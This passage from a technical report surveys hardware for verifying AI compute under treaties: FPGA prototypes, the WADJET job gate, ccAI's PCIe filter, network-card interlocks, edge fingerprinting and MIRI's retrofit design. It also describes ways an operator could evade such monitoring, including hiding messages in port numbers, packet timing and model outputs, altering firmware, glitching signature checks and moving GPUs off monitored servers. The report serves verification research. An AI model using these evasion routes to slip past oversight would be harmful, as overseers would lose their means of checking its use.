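*t*(register) + *t*(logic) + *t*(wiring) + *t*(setup) ≤ *T*

Here *T* is the time between ticks. The four delays are the time a flip-flop takes to output its value, the time the signal spends in logic, the time it spends in wires, and the time it must be stable before the next flip-flop can store it. An FPGA has longer delays, so it needs a larger *T*.

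An FPGA prototype may not match the chip where the circuit connects to something that runs at its own speed, such as external memory. If the memory takes 100 nanoseconds to respond, a circuit running at 100 MHz on the FPGA waits 10 clock cycles, while a 2 GHz chip waits 200. Both may compute the same results, but a slowdown measured on the FPGA could be badly wrong for the chip.

A chip can also start up differently from its FPGA prototype. The FPGA's configuration file usually gives each flip-flop a known initial value, but flip-flops on a manufactured chip hold unpredictable values until a reset signal sets them. If an engineer forgot to include a reset for the licence counter, the counter might start at zero every time on the FPGA but at a large random allowance on the chip.

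### How much larger and slower the circuit becomes

For *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), Kuon and Rose implemented a varied set of circuits both on an Altera FPGA and as layouts for ASICs, chips designed for a particular application. Both versions used 90 nm technology. Kuon and Rose rejected any circuit for which the two synthesis tools' flip-flop counts differed by more than 5%, since the tools might then have built quite different circuits from the same code.

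| Measure | FPGA compared with chip |
|---|---|
| Area, using only lookup tables and flip-flops | 35 times |
| Area, with fixed memory and multiplier blocks | As little as 18 times |
| Delay on the slowest path | 3–4 times |
| Power used by switching | About 14 times |

The area gap depends heavily on the circuit. Kuon and Rose estimated that it could fall below five times for designs that use the fixed blocks extensively. They also summarise the results of earlier researchers, who found gaps from about 7 to 88 times.

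Recent comparisons mostly use different process nodes for the FPGA and the chip. *Pipeline-Stage-Resolved Timing Characterization* (Darvishi, 2025) compares a 32-bit processor on a 20 nm FPGA with the same processor put through a commercial 7 nm design flow. The FPGA version reached 493 MHz on average and the chip version 1.85 GHz, about 3.7 times as fast. At the slow end of the manufacturing range, the chip version would reach 1.63 GHz. All these speeds come from timing analysis, not measurements of working hardware.

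Wiring accounted for 68% of the delay on the FPGA's slowest path, but only 27% on the chip's. Darvishi ran the FPGA's placement and routing software 30 times with different random starting points, and the speeds ranged from 472 to 510 MHz. A team comparing a design with and without a verification circuit could therefore see a difference of several per cent that the circuit did not cause, unless the team repeats both layouts many times.

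*Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) reports a smaller gap for a small cryptographic block. Laid out in ASAP7, the predictive 7 nm kit, the block reached 702 MHz, 1.71 times its speed on a Kintex-7 FPGA. The power estimate was much less stable, rising from 10.9 milliwatts after the software had placed the cells to 101 milliwatts after it had routed the wires. The figure for another FPGA was roughly 50 milliwatts, so the chip version would use about a fifth of that FPGA's power by the first estimate and about twice its power by the second.

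Kuon and Rose could attribute the gap they measured to the FPGA itself because they kept the process node the same. The two newer speed ratios combine the FPGA's disadvantage with the benefit of a more advanced process, so neither shows how much FPGAs have improved since 2007.

Other comparisons let the FPGA and ASIC use different circuits for the same task. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) uses ratios from earlier work in which an FPGA needs 4 times the area and 3 times the power of an ASIC to match its performance on neural networks, but the same area and power to match it on cryptography. These figures would suit a company choosing hardware for a data centre, but a team predicting the size of its own RTL on a chip needs a comparison like Kuon and Rose's.

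### When one FPGA is too small

The earlier estimate of 20 billion gates for an H100 also gives a rough count of the FPGAs needed to reproduce one. AMD's VP1902, announced in 2023 as the world's largest device of its kind, has about 8.5 million lookup tables, and makers of prototyping boards rate it at around 100 million gates. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* divides the size of a design by the capacity of one FPGA and rounds up. For an H100, this method gives 20 billion / 100 million = 200 FPGAs. A real system would need more because software can rarely fill every FPGA.

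However, an accelerator consists largely of copies of the same unit. The H100's design has 144 copies of its main processing unit. Even if these copies made up the whole chip, each would have fewer than 140 million gates and fit on two of these FPGAs. A more basic problem for academics is that Nvidia does not publish the H100's RTL. They can instead work with an open accelerator, many of which fit on a single FPGA.

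When a design needs several FPGAs, engineers divide it among them and send signals between the parts. There are usually far more signals than pins, so several signals take turns on each pin. If 8,000 signals share 1,000 pins, each pin carries eight values per tick of the design's clock. At 200 million values per second per pin, the design could run at no more than 25 MHz, even before counting the delay between the boards.

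FireSim, an open-source simulator from the University of California, Berkeley, handles differences in speed by separating simulated time from real time. Each part of the simulation advances by one tick only when it has received all its inputs for that tick. If the simulated memory should respond after 200 ticks, the data reaches the simulated processor after exactly 200 ticks, however long the FPGA has to wait for it. FireSim can therefore measure slowdowns that an ordinary FPGA prototype would get wrong. In 2018 its developers simulated a network of 1,024 four-core computers on rented cloud FPGAs at 3.4 MHz.

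Chip companies also use commercial emulators, large machines that run a complete design before manufacture. Cadence's Palladium Z3, launched in 2024, holds up to 48 billion gates, more than twice the estimated gate count of an H100. It uses specialised processors to calculate the state of the circuit, while some competing machines use FPGAs. Emulators can cost millions of dollars and typically run large designs at around 1 MHz.

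The speeds in the next table are round figures. The last column gives the time needed to simulate one second of a chip running at 2 GHz, close to the H100's top clock speed.

| Method | Typical speed | Time for one second of chip operation |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation of a large chip's RTL | 1 kHz or less | At least 23 days |
| Commercial emulator | 1 MHz | 33 minutes |
| FireSim's 1,024-computer network | 3.4 MHz | 10 minutes |
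| Design split over several FPGAs | 10 MHz | 3 minutes |
| Design on one FPGA | 100 MHz | 20 seconds |

Testing speed matters for verification hardware because some faults appear only after long use. A 32-bit counter that goes up by one each tick returns to zero after about 4.3 billion ticks. A single FPGA would reach that point in 43 seconds, but a software simulation at 1 kHz would take 50 days.

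### WADJET, a gate that checks each job

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026) describes a small FPGA circuit that lets an accelerator start a job only if a separate authority has approved it. The accelerator multiplies matrices. Software normally controls it by writing the data addresses and matrix sizes into its registers, then setting a start bit. The accelerator runs whatever the registers contain, so faulty or hostile software can change an address or repeat an old job.

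WADJET replaces the processor's direct connection to those registers with a gate. A job consists of 12 register writes, or 96 bytes, and goes through four steps:

1. The authority seals the job. It encrypts the complete list of writes with Ascon-AEAD128, a standard cipher for small devices, using a secret key that it shares with the gate. It also gives the job a sequence number and calculates a 128-bit tag from the job, the number and the key.
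2. The processor's software delivers the sealed job to the gate. It does not have the key, so it cannot read the job or make a valid tag for a different one.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a holding area and checks the tag. Any change to the job or its number makes the check fail. The gate then checks that the sequence number is higher than that of every job it has accepted since the last reset.
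4. If both checks pass, the gate first records the new sequence number, so that nobody can use the approval again. It then writes the 12 values to the accelerator's registers, with the start bit last.

The gate holds back the whole job because checking each write separately would allow parts of different approved jobs to be combined. In a software model, El-Hadedy delivered the first part of one approved job followed by the rest of another. Every write had a valid tag, but in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts the accelerator started with a combination that nobody had approved. When the gate checked complete jobs, it released none of these combinations.

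Software can still withhold a job, and if a later job goes through first, the withheld one can never run. An authority could use WADJET to prevent unapproved work but not to make the operator do approved work.

El-Hadedy tested the gate on a Zynq-7020, a chip that combines an Arm processor with a small FPGA. A second board acted as the authority. The workload came from SmolLM2, a small language model that needed 210 jobs for each pass. Over 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs.

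The attacks changed the tag, an address, the matrix sizes or the control settings, or repeated a job that had already run. The gate released none of the 12,600 altered jobs or 2,100 repeated ones. After each rejection, it accepted a new approved job without a restart.

Most of this evidence comes from the gate's own status register, because the processor cannot read the accelerator's registers. El-Hadedy also compared the accelerator's output with a software calculation for 1,980 approved jobs, and all matched. If the attempts with altered jobs were independent, the chance of releasing one would be below 0.024% at 95% confidence. El-Hadedy points out that these attempts repeat the same few kinds of change, so this figure is not a real attacker's success rate.

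A formal proof covers cases that the hardware tests did not, such as a write that arrives while the gate is busy. El-Hadedy listed 33 properties of the gate, including that it never writes to the accelerator unless the cipher has reported a valid tag. Software took about 15 seconds to prove that they hold for every possible sequence of inputs. To check that the proof would catch errors, El-Hadedy introduced 12 faults into the RTL, one at a time, and the proof failed each time.

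The proof treats the cipher as a black box that could output anything, so it does not show that the cipher itself works. Evidence for that comes from official test cases, which the cipher matches, and from the experiments, in which it behaved correctly. The proof covers the RTL but not the routed circuit, so it would not reveal an error that the FPGA tools introduced later.

### What would carry over from WADJET to a chip

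The gate uses 3,965 lookup tables and 6,685 flip-flops, about 7% and 6% of the Zynq-7020's total. It runs at 125 MHz with a timing margin of only 0.048 nanoseconds, but the accelerator's circuits limit the timing. Starting a job takes about 13 microseconds with the gate and 3 without it. El-Hadedy puts the extra time at 0.5–1.4% of a typical job.

On a chip, the RTL and its proof could stay the same, but all of these measurements would change. The delay as a percentage of job time is especially hard to transfer. The accelerator on the Zynq-7020 takes around 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds per job. If an accelerator a hundred times as fast ran jobs of the same size, an extra 10 microseconds would more than double the time of the shorter jobs. A faster gate and processor would reduce the delay, and larger jobs would make it matter less, but an engineer would have to measure both effects on the new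 system.

El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks, side channels and fault injection (deliberately causing errors, for instance by disturbing the power supply). WADJET also does not protect the data in memory. The authority fixes the matrix sizes, so it knows how much arithmetic it has approved, but it cannot tell what the numbers in the matrices represent.

The gate also depends on someone trustworthy controlling the FPGA's reset, clock and configuration. A reset erases the key and the record of past jobs. On this family of chips, software on the processor can reset the FPGA or load a different configuration, including one with no gate. El-Hadedy's design requires trusted start-up software to prevent this, but the prototype does not include it.

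Manufacturing the gate as part of a chip would remove the risk of reconfiguration, because nobody can load new logic into fixed silicon. But the chip would still need either a new key after every reset or memory that keeps the last sequence number without power.

For a treaty, the attacks that El-Hadedy leaves out matter more than the test results, because the host state could try all of them. Other states would also want to inspect the gate, but its design files are not public because they belong to a sponsored project. Those states would accept the proof only if they could run it on the RTL themselves.

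### Where researchers test protected accelerators

WADJET works with an unmodified accelerator because El-Hadedy could rearrange the connections around it inside the FPGA. Nobody outside the manufacturer can do this inside a finished GPU. Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs in *SoK*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. These designs give accelerators a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects data even from someone who controls the operating system. Most of them protect a cloud customer's data rather than check compliance with an agreement, but hardware for either purpose uses many of the same parts, including encryption, access control and proof of a device's identity.

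Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that 34 of the 51 designs need hardware changes, whether in the processor, the accelerator or the connection between them, and that 33 need changes to the accelerator's software. Only 12 of the design teams have published their source code, which makes the tests difficult for others to repeat.

The review also lists the devices researchers used. The count below places each design under the most realistic device it used, ranking commercial accelerators above FPGAs and FPGAs above simulators. GuardNN counts as an FPGA prototype because El-Hadedy describes one, although the review lists only a simulated device for it.

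| Test device | Designs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial accelerator | 23 | Graviton, ccAI, Nvidia's H100 |
| FPGA | 10 | ShEF, GuardNN, HyperTEE |
| Simulator only | 10 | MGX, TNPU, Plutus |
| Open accelerator design, test method unclear | 2 | sNPU, sIOPMP |
| No device listed | 6 | CURE, LITE |

All ten designs that researchers tested only in simulators would add an encryption engine to the accelerator itself. Academics cannot put a new circuit into a commercial accelerator, but a simulator lets them estimate how the circuit would affect speed without designing the whole chip. The estimate depends on what they assume about the circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, assumed that encryption and integrity checks would each take 40 clock cycles. In their simulation, protecting the data that passes between processor and accelerator added 40–45% to the time language models needed to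 generate text. The simulation cannot show whether engineers could build a circuit that takes only 40 cycles at the accelerator's clock speed.

Even the first row includes designs that did not test new circuits in a real accelerator. Graviton used Nvidia GPUs but imitated its proposed hardware changes in software. Others left the accelerator unchanged and put their protection elsewhere. ccAI, for example, put it in an FPGA between the host computer and a commercial GPU. Eight of the ten designs in the FPGA row protect accelerators that themselves run on FPGAs, so for most of them the FPGA is the intended product, not a stand-in for a chip.

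### What an area overhead means for another chip

HyperTEE, one of the designs in the review, uses a separate small processor to manage protected programs, so that attackers on the main processor cannot interfere. Bai, Li and colleagues, in *HyperTEE*, presented it in 2024 with an FPGA prototype and an area overhead of less than 1%. The area figure does not come from the FPGA. They obtained it by putting the design through a commercial flow for TSMC's 7 nm process:

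| Main cores | Main processor | Added subsystem | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 mm² | 0.34 mm² | 0.97% |
| 8 | 74 mm² | 0.34 mm² | 0.46% |
| 16 | 151 mm² | 0.51 mm² | 0.34% |
| 32 | 304 mm² | 1.5 mm² | 0.49% |
| 64 | 612 mm² | 1.5 mm² | 0.25% |

The same 0.34 mm² is almost 1% of the smallest processor and less than 0.5% of the next one. The largest version would take up 0.18% of an 814 mm² chip like the H100. A percentage therefore means little without the size of the host chip. A paper that gives the added area in mm² and names the process is much more useful to someone designing a different chip.

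The area also depends on how powerful the management processor has to be. Bai and colleagues could not fit the larger configurations on their FPGA system, so they measured response times on a smaller prototype and used them in a software simulation of up to 64 main cores. They concluded that two medium-sized management cores would be enough for the largest processor. If the simulation was too optimistic and the chip needed four, the subsystem would grow to about 2.8 mm², or 0.46% of the 64-core processor, so the conclusion that the overhead is below 1% would still hold.

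The speed results are less certain. On the FPGA, protected programs ran 2.0% slower on average with the medium-sized management core. In the 7 nm layout, the main cores could reach 2.5 GHz and the management cores only 750 MHz. The 2.0% would apply to such a chip only if the prototype kept roughly the same ratios between the two core clocks and between processor and memory speeds. If both kinds of core ran at the same clock speed on the FPGA, the management core would be more than three times as fast relative to the main cores as on the chip.

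Researchers who lack a 7 nm design kit may be tempted to use the percentage of extra lookup tables instead. *The Open-Source BlackParrot-BedRock Cache Coherence System* (2025) gives both kinds of figure for one change to a multicore processor, the replacement of a fixed memory controller with a programmable one:

| Part measured | Extra chip area | Extra lookup tables on FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole multicore processor | 4.08% | 6.32% |
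| Controller alone | 31% | 66% |

The two columns measure different things. Most of the extra area on the chip is memory for the controller's program. On the FPGA, that program goes into a ready-made memory block, which is not included in the lookup-table count. The FPGA figure was too high in this case, but it could be far too low for a circuit that needs a lot of memory and little logic.

A change that saves space on a chip may save none on an FPGA. *AMG* (2023) examined multipliers that give slightly inaccurate answers in order to use fewer resources. Most of those designed for chips did not bring similar savings on FPGAs. Removing a few gates makes a chip smaller, but on an FPGA the remaining gates may still need the same number of lookup tables.

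The chip area of an FPGA design can still be estimated roughly. *A fully parallel densely connected probabilistic Ising machine with inertia* (2026), which describes hardware for optimisation problems, converts a synthesised FPGA design into an equivalent number of NAND gates. It counts six gates for each flip-flop, adds 50% for wiring and other overheads, and multiplies the total by 0.027 µm², the area of a NAND gate in ASAP7. One of its circuits comes to 4.5 million gates, or 0.12 mm².

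The same method gives a first estimate for WADJET's gate. Its 6,685 flip-flops count as about 40,000 logic gates. A lookup table can replace anything from one logic gate to 20 or more, so the 3,965 tables might add between 4,000 and 79,000. With the 50% margin, the total is 66,000–179,000 logic gates, or 0.002–0.005 mm² at 7 nm. That is less than 0.001% of an H100's area, and WADJET's gate would still be tiny if the estimate were ten times too low. At 130 nm, using SkyWater's density, which already allows for wiring, it would take up about 0.3–0.7 mm² and fit easily on a shuttle.

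This kind of estimate is good enough for a circuit that appears once. For one that appears *n* times, the overhead is *n* × *b* / *A*, where *b* is the area of one copy and *A* is the area of the host chip. With 10,000 copies on an H100, each 0.001 mm² of error in *b* would change the total area of the copies by 10 mm², or 1.2% of the chip. Petrie's off-switch design needs thousands of security blocks, so estimating its overhead requires knowing the size of a single block far more precisely than an FPGA allows.

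## Verification devices placed beside real accelerators

Researchers can also connect an FPGA to a real accelerator and have it check the data that goes in and out. A data centre could install the same device that the researchers tested, so the FPGA isn't a stand-in for a future chip. The data centre would then see the slowdown that the researchers measured, at least with the same accelerator, connection and workload. The manufacturer doesn't have to reveal the accelerator's RTL or change its design. But the device can only check data that passes through the connection.

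### An FPGA on the PCIe link

A server's processor exchanges data and commands with an accelerator in small packets over PCIe. Each packet has a header with its type, sender and destination address, followed by the contents. All PCIe accelerators use the same packet format, so a device that works on packets needs to know little about the accelerator behind it. In *ccAI*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a device on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA to protect a cloud customer's model and data from the company that runs the servers.

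The customer's program runs in a trusted virtual machine, an area that the server's processor isolates from the operator's software. A small program there encrypts the sensitive data before it leaves for the accelerator. The FPGA then handles each packet in three steps:

1. It compares the packet's type and sender with a table of rules, and blocks anything unauthorised.
2. It uses a second table, which also covers addresses, to choose a treatment. It decrypts model weights and customer data and checks that nobody has altered them. Most commands travel unencrypted, but it checks them for changes too. Routine signals such as interrupts pass straight through.
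3. It forwards the packet to the accelerator. Results take the same path in reverse, and the FPGA encrypts them.

Data travels unencrypted between the FPGA and the accelerator, so the design calls for a sealed chassis around both, with pressure and temperature sensors to detect tampering.

Wang and colleagues tested the device with five accelerators: Nvidia's A100, its T4 and a gaming card from its RTX 4090 series, plus Tenstorrent's N150d and Enflame's S60. None needed new drivers or hardware changes. On the A100, the team ran nine language models with 1.3 to 83 billion parameters, compressing the largest ones to fit in the card's memory.

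| Test | Increase in response time |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on the A100, one question at a time | 0.05–0.71% |
| The same model, up to 12 short questions at once | 0.50–1.53% |
| The same model, 24 to 96 short questions at once | 5.15–5.67% |
| Nine models on the A100 | 0.02–4.76% |
| Five accelerators, each with a small model | 0.34–2.40% |

Wang and colleagues' overall range of 0.05–5.67% comes from the tests with Llama 2. The wait for the first piece of text grew by up to 6.13%. An early version without their optimisations took roughly eight to ten times as long to respond. The optimisations included handling requests in batches, so that the processor and the FPGA exchanged fewer messages, and spreading the encryption work over more processor cores.

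The overhead is small partly because answering questions puts little traffic on the PCIe link. Once a model is in the accelerator's memory, the link mainly carries the questions and answers. When the team halved the link's speed, the overhead for one question rose from 0.68% to 4.55%. They did not test training, in which accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, so these figures are weak evidence of the overhead in a large training run.

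The device uses 218,600 lookup tables, about 55 times as many as WADJET's gate, although the two FPGA families have different kinds of table. Encryption and integrity checks use 80% of the device's tables, and the packet filter uses 5%. A device that only allowed or blocked packets could therefore be much smaller.

Wang, Tang and colleagues announced the release of a ccAI product in their conference slides. This brings ccAI closer to deployment than the other designs in this section, but it is meant to protect cloud customers, which is a different job from the one a treaty device would have to do. The FPGA handles the model, data and commands going into the accelerator and the results coming out, but it has no access to the arithmetic in between. Its filter sorts packets by their headers and does not determine whether they belong to training or to ordinary use.

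The design also relies on the accelerator's firmware being trustworthy. A cloud customer can reasonably accept this, since the manufacturer gains nothing by helping the cloud company steal data. Under a treaty, the host state might install altered firmware that does extra work on data already in the accelerator's memory. The host state would probably also control the trusted virtual machine, because it would be both the operator and the customer.

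Each ccAI device serves a single accelerator with a PCIe connector. Many data-centre H100s instead use a socket called SXM. Wang and colleagues think their method could be adapted to such sockets, but only if the data travels in units with readable headers and the format is public.

### A network card that enforces rules

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to add a guarantee processor. The card connects a server to the rest of the cluster, so it handles the traffic of any job spread over many servers. They call a device in this position an interlock. It would encrypt everything that leaves the server, and it could limit which accelerators work together by controlling the keys. It could also read parts of the accelerator's memory over PCIe, repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results.

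One possible use is to check that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations. Each network card keeps a log of how many operations each accelerator has contributed, and sends the log with any data it transmits. The receiving card adds any accelerators missing from its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. B's log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, so A's card gets the correct total of 3,000. If the cards exchanged only totals, A's card would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The full log for a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB.

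The operator could try to cheat by splitting a large run into several smaller ones and passing the half-trained model from one to the next as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having auditors approve incoming data, or delaying it for months. The card also can't count operations itself, so it would need the accelerator's performance counters, a record of the accelerator's instructions or an estimate based on its power use. The first two again require some trust in the accelerator.

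Petrie and Aarne set an encryption target of 800 or 1,600 Gb/s, or at least a clear way to reach those speeds later, but they do not expect a first prototype to meet every requirement. In their plan, software reports each operation to the network card as the accelerator performs it, and the card checks the reports. They advise testing this on an existing programmable network card, or on an FPGA attached to a leading accelerator, and leaving security and auditability until later. Such a prototype could show whether the card can keep up with the reports and catch errors in them, but it would provide almost no evidence that the card could withstand a state trying to deceive it.

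### How the target compares with current hardware

The next table gives the speed in each direction, except for memory, where the figure is the total for reading and writing combined. The H100 figures are converted from Petrie and Aarne, and the range for FPGA products comes from Cankaya and colleagues.

| Connection or device | Speed (Gb/s) |
|---|---|
| Commercial FPGA network cards and taps | 10–400 |
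| Fastest PCIe link in the ccAI tests | 256 |
| H100's PCIe link | 512 |
| Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card (2025) | 800 |
| Target for the guarantee processor's encryption | 800 or 1,600 |
| H100's NVLink, which connects it to nearby GPUs | 3,600 |
| H100's memory | About 24,000 |

Commercial network cards had therefore reached the lower target by 2025, but the fastest of these FPGA products run at half that speed. Several FPGAs could share the work, because the proposed encryption method, AES-GCM, can process different blocks in parallel. Wang and colleagues did not report how fast their FPGA could encrypt, so their experiments support a speed of at most 256 Gb/s.

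If the hardware is too slow, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking only a random selection of the traffic for changes. Every block would carry what looks like an authentication tag, but only some of the tags would be real. An attacker who altered a block would not know whether the receiver would check it. This saves most of the work, but leaves the data unencrypted.

A faster network card would still miss the traffic on NVLink. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through NVLink switches, and only data that leaves the rack goes through the network cards. A rack could therefore do a great deal of work while its network cards had almost no traffic to check. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%. Both would require changing the GPU or the software that runs on it, which a separate device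 is supposed to avoid.

### Fingerprinting at the edge of the data centre

Much less traffic passes through a data centre's connection to the outside world, where Cankaya and colleagues put their device. They consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that answers customers' questions, with each GPU producing 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If every token is sent separately in a 200-byte message, the outgoing traffic is 100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes per second. This equals 40 GB/s, or 320 Gb/s, which is within the range of current FPGA products. They calculate that twelve hashing circuits could process 410 Gb/s and would fill 13% of an FPGA that costs about $4,000.

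Fingerprints alone would not stop an operator from hiding messages in the way the data is sent. For example, the sender can often choose an internet connection's port number. If port 5000 stands for 0 and port 5001 for 1, then 1,000 connections per second carry 125 bytes of hidden data per second, or about 10 MB a day. The device therefore replaces such numbers with random ones. If either side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a secret number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message.

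When an inspector asks for the data behind a fingerprint, the operator sends it to a separate facility, which repeats the computation to check that the output matches. Keeping a year of outgoing data could take 1,260 petabytes of storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and expect that more efficient storage would reduce the amount considerably.

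The biggest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers. Rounding differences can change the text when a computation is repeated, so inspectors have to tolerate small deviations, which the operator could use to encode the data. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors would not have to tolerate any deviations if they could repeat computations exactly.

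Cankaya and colleagues have so far run only a Python simulation, at about 39 Mb/s. The cluster in their example would need more than 8,000 times that speed. They argue that the design is feasible because existing products, such as the FPGA taps that the German stock exchange uses to timestamp trades, already do parts of the job. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts a comparatively small expense.

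### MIRI's retrofit design

Cankaya, the lead researcher on the Oxford proposal, has since extended it into a complete verification system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The draft proposes building the system from parts already on sale. Cankaya wants it to be deployable within weeks or months, and ideally to cost less than 1% of the price of the hardware it monitors.

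The monitored area can be smaller than a data centre. If a company only runs finished models, each group of a few hundred accelerators could have its own boundary, and the heavy traffic between those accelerators would stay inside it. A training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the much faster internal network, which might be practical only if the taps recorded random samples.

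To keep the operator's secrets on site, inspectors send their requests to an isolated room in the data centre with at least three separate sets of computers. The operator, the inspectors and a third party each trust a different set. Each set repeats the selected computation, and a verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree. A disagreement triggers an investigation.

Cankaya also describes an optional test of what is in a server's memory. The inspector asks for a randomly chosen piece of the data that the operator says is there, and times the reply. Reading local memory takes around 100 nanoseconds, and fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. The inspector could also fill all free memory with random data and test it in the same way, which would leave no room for a hidden program.

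Much of the system is still a plan, as this summary of the draft shows:

| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic | Commercial taps and optical splitters | A version tested against a hostile state |
| Removing hidden messages | A reprogrammed network switch, built at Rice University | The same function hardwired into an FPGA |
| Repeating a computation exactly | A proof of concept for a model with 4 billion parameters | Software fast enough for routine use |
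| Testing memory | Early experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design | A demonstration that timing can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Blocking radio and power-line signals | Specialist filters and shielded rooms | Versions cheap enough for whole data centres |

Nobody has yet combined these parts. A small demonstration could find faults in the protocol, but Cankaya relies just as much on physical monitoring. Guards, cameras and inspections would have to ensure that the taps stay connected and that no other cables exist.

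### Changing the firmware instead

New firmware can let an existing accelerator monitor itself without an extra device. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues did something similar with Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre AI accelerator. Like ccAI, their system protects private models and data from a cloud operator, but it does not rely on the server's processor.

The server first loads the encrypted model and data into the accelerator's memory. The firmware then cuts off the server's access to that memory and decrypts the contents. Before anything runs, it checks that nobody has inserted or changed a task. When the work is finished, it encrypts the results and restores the server's access. These steps slowed a language model with 125 million parameters by 0.91% and one with 8 billion by 0.028%. Training a small language model took 0.16% longer.

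Firmware could give a verification system much of what external devices lack, because it handles every task before the chip performs it, including tasks that cause no outside traffic. Dhar and colleagues did not use firmware to count operations or enforce limits, but a manufacturer could probably add these functions.

Access is the main difficulty. Dhar and colleagues worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, and their design accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A university without Nvidia's cooperation could not do the same on an H100. The manufacturer's signature is also weak evidence for a rival state. If China promised to limit its use of Ascend chips, American inspectors would have to trust firmware signed by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia. A state might also be able to cheat without the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne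 describe attacks that disturb a chip's power supply as it checks the signature, which can make it accept unauthorised firmware.

### Whether separate devices avoid the fabrication barrier

An accelerator needs a leading-edge process because it has to do a lot of arithmetic with limited power. A verification device on the accelerator's connection only has to keep up with the traffic, so researchers might be able to build it with older technology. They could then test and deploy it without a place on a 7 nm shuttle. It would also work with accelerators already in use, including those of countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips, whereas adding new circuits to accelerators would take years.

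Buying an FPGA avoids the fabrication barrier because another company has already manufactured the chip. Intel made the Agilex 7 used for ccAI on a 10 nm process, which is hardly mature technology, and buyers have to trust Intel. Cankaya and colleagues see an advantage in FPGAs against sabotage, since a saboteur in the factory cannot know which circuit the customer will load later. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure might make it easier to inspect.

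A state that wanted to check the whole design could instead have a chip made on an open 130 nm process. SHA3-256, a common hashing method, processes 1,088 bits in 24 steps. A circuit that performs one step per clock cycle at 100 MHz can hash about 4.5 Gb/s, so the 320 Gb/s in the Oxford example would take 71 copies. At an assumed 50,000 gates each, the copies would cover about 22 mm² at SkyWater's density, slightly more than the largest slot on Cadence's shuttle. For 1,600 Gb/s, the area would be about 110 mm². Chips of that size are possible at 130 nm but would need a private run.

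Getting the data on and off the chip would be harder than hashing it. Fast network links carry 100 Gb/s or more on a single channel, and none of the open kits includes a circuit that fast. A chip with slower connections would need hundreds of them.

Mature nodes are more promising for the work after hashing. In one example, Cankaya and colleagues calculate one fingerprint for 150 packets. If each packet has 200 bytes, 30,000 bytes of traffic are reduced to a 32-byte fingerprint, which cuts 320 Gb/s to about 0.34 Gb/s. A small 130 nm chip could sign, store or compare fingerprints at that rate, while a commercial FPGA did the hashing. Inspectors would still need to know that the FPGA was hashing the real traffic. An optical splitter could send the same data to a second FPGA from a different supplier, and the small chip could check that both produced the same fingerprints.

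Cankaya suggests a similar division of work for repeating computations. A simple trusted device gives the inputs to a fast but untrusted accelerator and compares the accelerator's result with the operator's claim. The accelerator never receives the claimed result, so malicious software on it could not copy the answer.

A verification device at the edge of the data centre can keep up with the traffic but reveals little about the work inside. Placing it closer to the accelerators would reveal more, but the traffic soon exceeds what current FPGAs can handle. This is less of a problem for checking how a company uses finished models than for checking training, where most of the relevant data moves between accelerators.

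Another weakness is undeclared connections, such as a second cable or signals sent by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically limit such hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, but sending a 500-word answer would take less than half a minute. The limit would therefore protect much better against theft of a secretly trained model than against someone secretly asking a model for advice.

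Some computation produces no outside traffic until it is finished. According to Dhar and colleagues, a language model with 8 billion parameters uses 17.4 GB at ordinary precision, so an A100 with 80 GB of memory has room for a hidden copy next to a declared model of the same size. Inspectors can look for hidden work indirectly by adding up how much time and memory the declared work should have used. This might expose a cluster that spends half its time on secret training, but it would be much less likely to reveal a job that used 1% of the capacity, because accelerators are rarely busy all the time.

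The operator could also move a GPU away from the device to an unmonitored server, where it would work as well as before. Inspectors might notice that the device had stopped receiving traffic, but the device could not stop the GPU from running. Petrie's security blocks would still stop a stolen chip once its licence ran out, because they are part of the chip. An external device can do this only if the accelerator has been modified to depend on it, or if both are locked in an enclosure that disables the accelerator when opened.

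## How tamper resistance and inspection depend on the process node

A state that hosts an accelerator could physically attack the verification circuit inside it. The RTL determines how the circuit responds to a forged licence, a flipped bit or a sensor alarm, so that response is the same on every platform. But the current a gate draws, the voltage at which it fails and the width of its wires depend on the manufactured chip, so researchers have to measure them again after every move to a new process.

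| Property | What carries over with the RTL | What needs new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Side-channel leakage | How the circuit splits up or hides its secrets | Data-dependent current and background noise |
| Response to faults | What the circuit does after a bit flips | Which bits flip, and how easily |
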